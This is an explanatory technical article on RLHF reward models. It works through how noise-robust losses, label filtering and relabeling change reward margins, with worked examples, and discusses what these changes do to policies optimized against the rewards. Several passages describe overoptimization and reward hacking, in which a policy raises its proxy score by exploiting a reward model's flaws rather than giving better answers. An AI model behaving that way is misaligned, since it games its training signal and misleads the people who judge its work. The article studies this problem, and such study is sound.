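# How Noise-Robust Training of Reward Models Affects the Policies Optimized Against Them

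## From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a single score, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Some of the recorded preferences are wrong, because labelers make mistakes or someone has tampered with the data. Researchers have built training losses and data filters that limit the harm these labels do to the reward model. These methods also change how far apart the scores are and how much confidence they imply, which can affect any language model trained against them.

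### The reward model

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. People then compare responses, because choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person comparing them preferred the second answer.

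To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The score of one response minus the score of another is the margin, Δ. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

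A margin of 0 means even odds. A margin of 1 implies that people prefer A 73% of the time, and a margin of 4 implies 98%. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Doubling every score doubles the margins, which makes the predictions more confident.

Training minimizes the logistic loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. The loss is 0.02 when the reward model scores the winner 4 points above the loser, and 4.02 when it scores the winner 4 points below. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so a pair that the model already ranks in the recorded order by a wide margin has almost no further effect on it, while a label that contradicts a confident prediction has nearly the largest effect possible. Many mislabeled pairs contradict confident predictions,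 and robust losses change how much those pairs affect the model.

The loss also determines how wide a margin should be. If A beats B in a share q of many judgments of the same pair, the average loss is lowest at Δ = log(q/(1 − q)), which is about 1.1 when A wins three times out of four. If A wins every time, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so only the limits of the network and of training keep the margin from growing.

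This is still the usual way to train a reward model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, trains reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on data from a pool of 155,577 comparisons, with one set of labels from people and another from an AI judge.

### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy before optimization is the reference policy, π₀. The policy is optimized for a learned score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want.

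Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The reference policy writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This shifts the distribution of outputs, and the usual measure of the shift is KL divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-n the conventional value is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

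The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw falls uniformly on that scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The formula is the average log of that density over the selected responses. It assumes that draws never tie, and it overstates the shift for a policy that often repeats itself. The value grows slowly with n, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

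Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting policy π₀. The optimal policy is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, and so is highest when the two are equal. Under the optimal policy, the odds of response A against response B are the odds under π₀ times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. With β = 0.5, a Δ of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a Δ of 2 by about 55.

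Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because it involves a sum over every possible text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches it in small steps. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. The update makes responses that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule keeps each update small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with four responses per prompt to test policies trained on filtered data.

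### Random flips, disagreement and consistent error

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least three different problems in the comparisons.

A random flip is an accident in which the labeler prefers A but the record shows B. The simplest model reverses each label with the same probability, the flip rate ε, whatever the responses contain. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate this and also a labeler who errs more often when two responses are close in quality. Their second labeler prefers A with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the true margin and a larger γ means more errors. This is the Bradley-Terry model with every margin divided by γ, so an ordinary reward model can fit such labels without correction. Uniform flips do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, because even an obviously better response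 loses a share ε of its comparisons.

Labelers also disagree for reasons other than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair. Leaving out cases where no one had more than a mild preference, labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements, they most often found differences of taste or ambiguous prompts. Differing preferences about length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while factual errors or other defects in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Standard reward models still gave the disputed pairs margins similar to those of pairs on which labelers agreed.

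Whether a minority vote counts as a corrupted comparison depends on whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal that researchers should keep when it comes from personal beliefs and experience.

Consistent error follows a recognizable feature of the responses or the task, so a reward model can learn it as a rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested AI judges on 23 answers padded with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are old, but the mechanism is general, and a reward model trained on such labels will learn to favor repetition.

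People's errors can also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the least consistent raters from their data and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors that cancel out would have moved the mean much less, though the dropped raters may also have held different views. The researchers also argue that some raters have no preference at all about what they are judging. A flip rate makes little sense for those labels because there is no right answer to reverse.

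More labels per pair would correct random flips, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, and would give a better estimate of how opinion divides. They would not correct a consistent error, because adding labels makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

### How noisy are real comparisons?

Estimates of 20 to 40% label noise recur in work on robust reward models. Many trace back to a table that Gao, Alon and Metzler compiled from earlier papers. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reprints part of the table to motivate its filtering method, CRM. Pan and colleagues instead ran Cleanlab, a program which flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

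| Dataset | Noise rate | Method | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 15.0–37.0% | Disagreement between two people, or between an AI judge and a person | Zhang, Jing and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 21.3–27.0% | Reward models or an AI judge against a reference | Zhang, Jing and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | 22.0–36.0% | AI judge against people's votes | Zhang, Jing and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 34.8% | Reward model against recorded labels | Zhang, Jing and colleagues |
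| SHP | 35.5–41.9% | Apparently a copying error (see below) | Zhang, Jing and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP | 47.77% | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |

None of these is a measured flip rate. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, the human part of the range is 19–37%, which is the rate at which two labelers disagreed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them. Even if every disagreement were a mistake, 19% would be too high a flip rate, because two people who each err independently with probability ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which puts ε near 11%. High raw agreement can also understate the noise.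 According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), human judges on MT-Bench agree 82.7% of the time but reach only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The SHP row shows that such numbers can be attributed to the wrong dataset when they are cited. In the original table by Gao, Alon and Metzler, SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, has a rate of 26.3%, and the range from 35.5% upward belongs to data from Meta. The 35.5% is a reward model's test error. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's safety reward model matches 64.5% of the labels on the company's safety test set. The model's accuracy is 94.3% on pairs where labelers had the strongest preference and 55.3% where they had the weakest, so much of this "noise" is in pairs that people could barely tell apart.

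Cleanlab flags labels that look out of place, so it counts reasonable minority opinions as errors and misses errors that follow a pattern. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, looks nearly clean, with an estimated error rate of 6.09%, and Pan and colleagues treat it as reliable ground truth. Yet in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model often scores UltraFeedback's rejected response above the chosen one. The estimate for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, may be too high because Pan and colleagues apparently split each pair and judged every response alone. They list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the training set. A poor response can be preferred over a worse one, and its label then looks wrong when the response is judged alone.

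The estimates are good evidence that preference labels are unreliable, but they are poor values for ε. A method that relies on them may try to correct real differences of opinion as if they were labeling errors.

### A trusted model in place of people

To measure how bad labels affect a policy, researchers need a way to tell how good its responses really are. Asking people to judge every response is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth by definition.

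In the experiment, a policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring one as the winner. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on 90% of 100,000 such comparisons, and the researchers hold out the rest for testing. They then use best-of-n or PPO to optimize the policy for the proxy reward, and score the results with the gold model. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

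The design is useful for studying noise because the experimenter knows every correct label and can reverse an exact share of them. Gao, Alon and Metzler reversed labels at rates from 5% to 50%, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model.

Using a gold model in place of human labelers has limits. A single gold model always gives the same pair the same label, so flipping its labels at random tests only random errors. Labels that always favor the higher score also don't record how close the two scores were, which is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton had to rescale their proxy scores. And a gold model has flaws, so a high gold score is weaker evidence of quality than the approval of the people the model replaces.

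Within those limits, the setup can be used to test how noise-robust training affects a policy. A reward model less influenced by wrong labels may rank responses more accurately, leaving less room for reward hacking, in which a policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the model's flaws rather than by giving better responses. But the model may also assign wider margins to the responses it still ranks wrongly, which would push the policy harder toward those errors. The question is which effect prevails, and under what conditions.

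## How robust losses shrink or widen margins

A robust loss can make margins narrower or wider, depending on its formula and on how many labels bear on each pair. One example brings out the differences. Suppose that 90% of careful judgments prefer response A to response B, so the true margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Labeling accidents then reverse each label with probability ε = 0.2, the low end of the range that papers usually quote. A wins in the records when a judgment for A survives or a judgment for B flips, which happens in a share

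p̃ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Let the margin Δ be A's score minus B's, and let ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) be the logistic loss. A label for A contributes a loss of ℓ(Δ), and a label for B contributes ℓ(−Δ). The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pulls on the margin, and the fitted margin is the point where the pulls toward A and B balance. The papers that introduced these losses don't include this example, but each formula gives a margin for it.

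If the pair has many labels, the reward model has to fit the 74%. If the pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to fit that pair separately from all others, the model can memorize it, and the margin then depends only on how the loss treats a single label. Real training falls between these cases. A comparison often has just one label, but the network scores similar pairs with the same parameters, so their labels act partly as repeated labels for one pair. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) makes the same approximation for image classifiers, treating several similar pictures, each with its own label, as one example seen several times.

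### The plain logistic loss

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a response with a true preference of 90% wins 74% of its recorded comparisons. With many labels, the plain logistic loss fits this observed share, so the margin is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half the true value of 2.20. Larger margins shrink by a greater proportion. Flips reduce the margin from 0.20 to 0.12 for a true preference of 55%, and from 4.60 to 1.35 for one of 99%. No margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because a response that should always lose still wins 20% of its recorded comparisons.

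Multiplying every score by a constant therefore can't undo the damage. With flipped labels, the scores also can't fit all the data at once. If response A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts A 4.39 above C. After flipping, the data imply margins of 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C and 1.34 for A over C, and no three scores have those differences.

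When the reward model memorizes a pair, the margin Δ can grow without limit, although the gradient that widens it shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ). The margin grows in favor of whichever response was recorded as the winner, and in the example a single label has a 26% chance of recording B as the winner.

The same thing happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. DPO also uses the logistic loss, with β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) in place of the reward. According to *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), these implied rewards overfit, and their magnitudes tend toward infinity. Researchers developed several robust losses for DPO first, and the formulas carry over to reward models because only the definition of Δ changes.

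A low enough training loss is a sign that memorization has begun. With many labels, the average logistic loss on the example pair can't go below 0.57, the value at Δ = 1.05, unless the network is fitting individual labels. *Label Noise* (2023) builds a method on the fact that noisy labels imply a minimum achievable loss. Using a bound to keep the training loss from falling below that minimum can prevent the overfitting.

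### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a mixture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, apply it to reward models with the loss

(1 − α)·ℓ(Δ) + α·ℓ(−Δ)

where Δ is the margin of the recorded winner and α is a small constant. Because log(1 + e^Δ) = Δ + log(1 + e^(−Δ)), it is always true that ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ. The smoothed loss is therefore ℓ(Δ) + αΔ, the ordinary loss plus a charge on the margin.

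With α = 0.1 and many labels, the fitted probability is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692, and the margin shrinks from 1.05 to 0.81. Label flips had already moved the preference toward even odds, and smoothing moves it further.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), a variant of DPO, sets α equal to the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the loss that accounts for flips exactly. cDPO has the same effect on the fitted probability as flipping the labels again at the same rate, so it shrinks the margin further instead of correcting it. With α = 0.2, the example's margin is 0.59, about a quarter of the true margin.

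Smoothing is much more useful on memorized pairs. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) + α, which reaches zero at σ(Δ) = 1 − α, so the margin stops at

Δ = log((1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1, the margin stops growing at 2.20. This matches the true margin in the example only by coincidence, since the stopping point is the same for every pair. If the network memorizes the training labels, a pair that careful judges split 55 to 45 on also ends up at 2.20, and a pair with a flipped label ends up at 2.20 in the wrong direction.

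Wang and colleagues observed the effect of the stopping point. They trained ten reward models on the same data, ranked the comparisons by their average margin across the models, and trained a new reward model on the top 10%. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. They think this model had learned surface patterns. With smoothed labels, the training loss could not reach zero, and they report a significant improvement in performance.

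### Flip correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan propose a loss that removes the effect of flips on average:

L(Δ) = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(Δ) − ε·ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

They call the method rDPO when it trains a policy directly, and rPPO when it trains a reward model that PPO then uses. To see why it works, suppose that the correct label favors A. The records show A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected loss is (1 − ε)·L(Δ) + ε·L(−Δ). When the formula goes in for L, the ℓ(−Δ) terms cancel and what remains is ℓ(Δ), the loss that the correct label would have produced. The fitted probability in the example is

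σ(Δ) = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9

so the margin is 2.20, as it should be.

The identity ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ puts the corrected loss in a simpler form:

L(Δ) = ℓ(Δ) − Δ·ε/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the flip-corrected loss is ℓ(Δ) − Δ/3, so it rewards the wide margins that label smoothing penalizes. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version of this result for classifiers, which is that loss correction is label smoothing with a negative rate when flips are equally likely in both directions. In the notation used here, a flip rate of 20% corresponds to α = −1/3.

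On a pair with one label, the flip-corrected loss has no minimum. It falls below zero and keeps falling by at least a third of a point for each further point of margin. The plain logistic loss also has no minimum, but its slope approaches zero as the margin grows. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the margin directly to fit one label, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the margin is about 7 with the logistic loss and about 335 with the flip-corrected loss.

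Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), as an addition to the gradient weight of every comparison. They point out that it makes all updates more aggressive, including those in the wrong direction when a label has flipped. They argue that because flips are in the minority, the average update moves in the right direction faster than under DPO or cDPO. This holds when many labels affect the same parameters, but not when the network can fit a flipped pair independently of the others.

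Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the network's outputs are bounded, which keeps margins from growing without limit. Without a bound, the noise in the loss grows with the margin. For a pair whose correct label favors A, random flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))·|Δ|/(1 − 2ε), or two thirds of the margin at ε = 0.2. Even with the bound, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

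The corrected loss has no finite minimum when 80% or more of a pair's labels agree, because the formula then gives a probability of 1 or higher. On the example pair, this happens about half the time with ten labels and still about 10% of the time with a hundred. The plain logistic loss lacks a finite minimum only when all the labels agree, which happens about 5% of the time with ten labels. Similarly, in Liu's theory of classifiers, loss correction very probably improves predictions on examples that appear many times, compared with memorizing the noisy labels, but it has a non-negligible chance of worsening predictions on rare ones. Liu also finds cases in which label smoothing does better than loss correction, even though correction uses the true noise rates.

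An error in ε has a similar effect. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 25% when the true rate is 20%, the example's margin rises from 2.20 to 3.89. At an assumed rate of 26% or more, no finite margin minimizes the loss, however many labels there are. Underestimating the rate is safer. An assumed rate of 15% gives a margin of 1.68.

Wei and colleagues show that the corrected loss can fall far below zero when the assumed flip rate is too high. On Waveform, a small classification dataset, a classifier trained on clean labels has an average loss of 0.18. With 20% of labels flipped, the correction for a 20% flip rate gives 0.22, close to the clean value. The same correction gives −28 when only 10% of the labels are flipped and −333 when none are. A correction for 30% flips gives −61,893 on data with 10% flips. The clean logistic loss cannot be negative, so a clearly negative training loss means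 that the assumed flip rate is too high or that the model is fitting individual labels.

In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, but tuning for accuracy may not determine the scale of the margins. Wei and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Accuracy was 85.1% without smoothing and 88.9% with either strong positive or strong negative smoothing, although the two have opposite effects on confidence. At higher noise rates negative smoothing did better, but the researchers warn that it can also make a model confident in wrong predictions. They had better results when they trained with the ordinary loss first and switched to negative smoothing once the model had learned the easy examples.

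### Flips inside the likelihood

There is another way to use a known flip rate, which is to put it into the predicted probability:

−log[(1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)]

Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its expected value differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still in the right place when labels are plentiful. At the minimum, the bracket equals 0.74, so σ(Δ) = 0.9 and the margin is again 2.20.

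On a single label, this loss behaves far better than flip correction. It stays between −log(1 − ε) = 0.22, when the model is sure that the label is right, and −log ε = 1.61, when the model is sure that it is wrong. The loss still has no minimum at any finite margin, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, as with the logistic loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls this loss forward correction and the flip-corrected form backward correction. It compares the two on image and text classifiers, and forward correction did better in the paper's experiments.

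*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood but learns a separate flip rate for each labeler during training. Its algorithm alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability w that each label is correct, given the current model and the labeler's reliability. The second trains the model with w as a soft label and resets each labeler's reliability to the average w of that labeler's labels.

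In the example, with the model at 90% and a labeler who is right 80% of the time, a label for A gets w = 0.97 and a label for B gets w = 0.31. The value for B is correct because B wins 26% of the recorded comparisons, and of those 26 percentage points, 8 are real preferences for B and 18 are flipped judgments for A. Averaged over all labels, the soft target is 0.90, so the model stays at 90%, as it should.

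The proof that this procedure recovers a labeler's reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model. A model that has memorized its data assigns every recorded winner a probability near 1, so every w is close to 1, the estimated flip rate drops to zero, and the loss reverts to the plain logistic loss. Cao and colleagues observe that their loss acts like label smoothing early in training, while predictions are still near 50%, so the protection is strongest before memorization starts.

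### R3M and its cap on the slope

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, start from a different picture of the noise. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels are fine and that a few are outliers, possibly malicious ones. Each comparison gets its own correction term δ, which can explain away a label that the scores contradict, and a penalty discourages the use of δ:

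ℓ(Δ + δ) + λ·|δ|

For a given Δ, the best δ has a simple formula. Raising δ by a small amount lowers the first term by 1 − σ(Δ + δ) per unit and costs λ per unit. It pays to raise δ until the two are equal, which happens at Δ + δ = log((1 − λ)/λ). If Δ is already above that value, δ stays at zero. Write t for log((1 − λ)/λ) and put the best δ back into the loss:

- if Δ ≥ t, the loss is ℓ(Δ), unchanged;
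- if Δ < t, the loss is a straight line, −log(1 − λ) + λ·(t − Δ).

Minimizing over δ thus gives the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ in magnitude, however badly a label contradicts the model. With λ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a margin of 4 incurs a loss of 0.73, compared with 4.02 under the plain logistic loss.

The cap changes the balance of pulls. With λ = 0.1, the labels for B in the example all pull at the maximum of 0.1, while the labels for A pull with the usual 1 − σ(Δ) once the margin is above t. The two sides balance when p̃·(1 − σ(Δ)) = λ·(1 − p̃), so

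Δ = log(p̃/(λ(1 − p̃)) − 1) = log(0.74/0.026 − 1) = 3.31

This margin is wider than the true 2.20 and corresponds to a 96% preference. The loss weakens every label for B, including the 8 of 26 percentage points that reflect real preferences.

Margins widen even more for pairs whose labels are almost evenly split. When λ is below one half, any pair with a majority label gets a margin of at least t, because below t every label has equal influence and the majority determines which way the margin moves. With λ = 0.1, a pair whose labels split 51 to 49 gets a margin of 2.24, as if people preferred the winner 90% of the time. If the split reflects a real difference of taste, R3M's margin greatly overstates the preference for the winner.

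The effect depends on λ, which developers tune. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in their robot-control experiments and from 0.65 to 0.85 for language models, where they combined R3M with DPO. In the language-model range, the cap affects only labels that contradict the model by a margin of at least 0.62 for λ = 0.65 and 1.73 for λ = 0.85. The example's margin is between 1.05 and 1.22, close to that of the plain loss. R3M used the correction term on 1.2% of the comparisons in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarization dataset, which is consistent with the idea that outliers are sparse. A true margin of 2.20 would require λ = 0.28, but that value would be wrong for other pairs.

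R3M misses the true margin here, but this is not a fair test of it, because it was designed for sparse outliers and here 20% of all labels are flipped at random. Its theory requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the dataset, while the number of random flips grows in proportion to it.

The theorem also supports the method less than it appears to. It sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n comparisons but sums the penalties. Multiplying through by n gives λ = 1 in the per-comparison formula above. The slope of the logistic loss is always below 1, so at that setting the cap never applies and every δ is zero. The guarantee therefore describes the plain logistic loss with bounded rewards. The evidence for smaller values of λ comes from Bukharin and colleagues' experiments.

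Once the margin on a memorized pair exceeds t, R3M behaves like the plain loss, so the margin can grow without limit. A flipped label still pushes the margin in the wrong direction, but the size of its gradient with respect to the margin is at most λ, so similar pairs with correct labels can more easily outweigh its effect.

### Symmetric losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the flip rate altogether. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K, whatever z is. Three examples are

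- the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z);
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat on either side;
- the unhinged loss, 1 − z.

The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded, so a single label can do only limited harm. The average loss on a pair with many labels is p̃·ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̃)·ℓ(−Δ). Substituting K − ℓ(Δ) for ℓ(−Δ) turns this into

(2p̃ − 1)·ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̃)·K

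Flips change the constant at the end and the factor in front of ℓ(Δ), which falls from 0.8 to 0.48 in the example. If ε is below one half, the factor keeps its sign, so the same margins minimize the loss with and without flips, and the developer does not need to know ε.

The formula also shows that the method discards the strength of a preference. Whenever A wins more than half the time, the best margin is the one that minimizes ℓ(Δ), whatever the exact value of p̃. Under the ramp loss, every margin of 1 or more is equally good, for a 51% preference as much as for a 99% preference. Under the sigmoid loss, a wider margin is always slightly better, so no exact minimum exists. The loss therefore determines which response should score higher, but the size of the margin depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the limits of the network. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that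 symmetric losses do not recover the size of the reward, but argue that ranking responses correctly is enough for a policy to improve on its reference policy.

Their test of reward accuracy used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit having the higher reward. The network was trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs, long enough to memorize many labels. With no labels flipped, the ramp loss ranked 92.2% of test pairs correctly and the logistic loss 89.8%. With 20% of labels flipped, the ramp loss ranked 86.8% correctly and the logistic loss 73.9%. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell to 70.8% for the ramp loss and 58.3% for the logistic loss. The unhinged loss reached only 77.7% even with no labels flipped.

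This advantage in ranking must come from limited data, because with enough labels on the pair even the plain logistic loss gives A the higher score. The symmetric losses do better when labels are few because a label that contradicts a confident score has almost no effect on training. At a margin of 4, such a label produces a gradient with respect to the margin of magnitude 0.98 under the logistic loss, 1.32 under flip correction at ε = 0.2, 0.10 under R3M at λ = 0.1 and 0.02 under the sigmoid loss. However, a correct label has just as little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

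The unhinged loss also helps explain flip correction. At ε = 0.2, the flip-corrected loss is the logistic loss plus one third of the unhinged loss, apart from a constant. Only the logistic part has a natural scale, and on a memorized pair nothing counters the unhinged part's push toward a wider margin.

### Margins added to the loss

Some developers train reward models explicitly for wider margins. Wang and colleagues average the margins that their ten reward models give each comparison, then use this average, μ, as a target in a new round of training. Their printed formula subtracts μ outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant and not affect training, so they presumably meant −log σ(Δ − μ).

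With many labels, that loss shifts the fitted margin up by exactly μ. If the earlier models gave the example pair a margin of 1.05, the new one gives it 2.09. This is close to the true margin only by luck, since the method doubles every such margin whether or not flips had shrunk it. The margin on a memorized pair still has no limit. In the researchers' tests, a reward model with added margins and no other protection overfitted the noise much as the baseline did. Its accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, and its accuracy on labels from GPT-4 fluctuated widely.

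The table gives the example's margin under each loss. The memorized pair's margin favors the recorded winner, whether or not the record is correct.

| Loss | Pair with many labels (true margin 2.20) | Memorized pair with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 1.05 | No limit, but the pull fades |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 (cDPO) | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.2 (rDPO, rPPO) | 2.20 | No limit, and the pull never drops below 1/3 |
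| Flips inside the likelihood, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 | No limit, but the pull fades |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 3.31 | No limit, but the pull fades |
| R3M, λ = 0.65 to 0.85 | 1.22 to 1.05 | No limit, but the pull fades |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | No limit, but the pull fades | No limit, but the pull fades |
| Ramp (symmetric) | Any margin of 1 or more | Any margin of 1 or more |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | No limit, with a constant pull | No limit, with a constant pull |
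| Logistic with added margin, μ = 1.05 | 2.09 | No limit, but the pull fades |

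## What filtering and relabeling do to the learned reward

A robust loss keeps every comparison and limits the harm a wrong label can do. Filtering drops the comparisons that look mislabeled, and relabeling swaps their winner and loser. The reward model then trains on the resulting data, usually with the plain logistic loss, so the effect on its margins depends on which labels the cleaning removes or reverses.

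In the earlier example, the true preference for A is 90% and the flip rate is 20%. Of 100 recorded labels, 74 favor A, including 2 flips, and 26 favor B, including 18 flips. A perfect filter drops the 20 flipped labels, which restores the 90% preference and the margin of 2.20. If a filter instead drops every minority label, the remaining labels all favor A, and the reward model's margin grows until training stops.

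| Treatment | Labels left for A and B | Share for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 and 26 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Drop exactly the flips | 72 and 8 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Reverse exactly the flips | 90 and 10 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Drop the 20 labels with the highest loss | 74 and 6 | 92.5% | 2.51 |
| Reverse the 20 labels with the highest loss | 94 and 6 | 94% | 2.75 |
| Drop or reverse every minority label | 74 or 100, and 0 | 100% | No limit |

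No filter that relies only on the responses and their labels can match the perfect filter. All 26 labels for B belong to the same pair of responses and have the same loss, so such a filter can't tell the 18 accidental labels from the 8 that reflect real opinions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that when noise rates vary from example to example, noisy labels alone generally can't identify those rates. The recorded 74% could come from a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, a 74% preference with no flips, or a unanimous preference with 26% flipped.

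Knowing the overall flip rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of all labels come from pairs like this one and half from closer pairs, where careful judges prefer the better response 60% of the time. For every 100 labels, a filter that drops the 20 with the highest loss first removes all 13 minority labels from the clear pairs, then 7 from the closer pairs. The learned margin then has no limit for the clear pairs, and for the closer pairs it is 0.62 instead of the true 0.41.

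### The vote of several reward models

In an early study of how to find bad preference labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They call a pair's average margin across the models its preference strength. This was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models still ranked those pairs against the recorded label after training on it.

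The average margins varied widely. On a request for a singer's home address, the refusal scored 9.16 points above the compliant answer, which implies a 99.99% preference for the refusal. When someone asked for help with a running routine and both responses were clarifying questions, the margin was 0.0027.

To test the vote, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the group with the lowest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. GPT-4 makes mistakes and may share some of the reward models' biases, but a rise this steep is still good evidence that a strongly negative preference strength usually indicates a wrong label.

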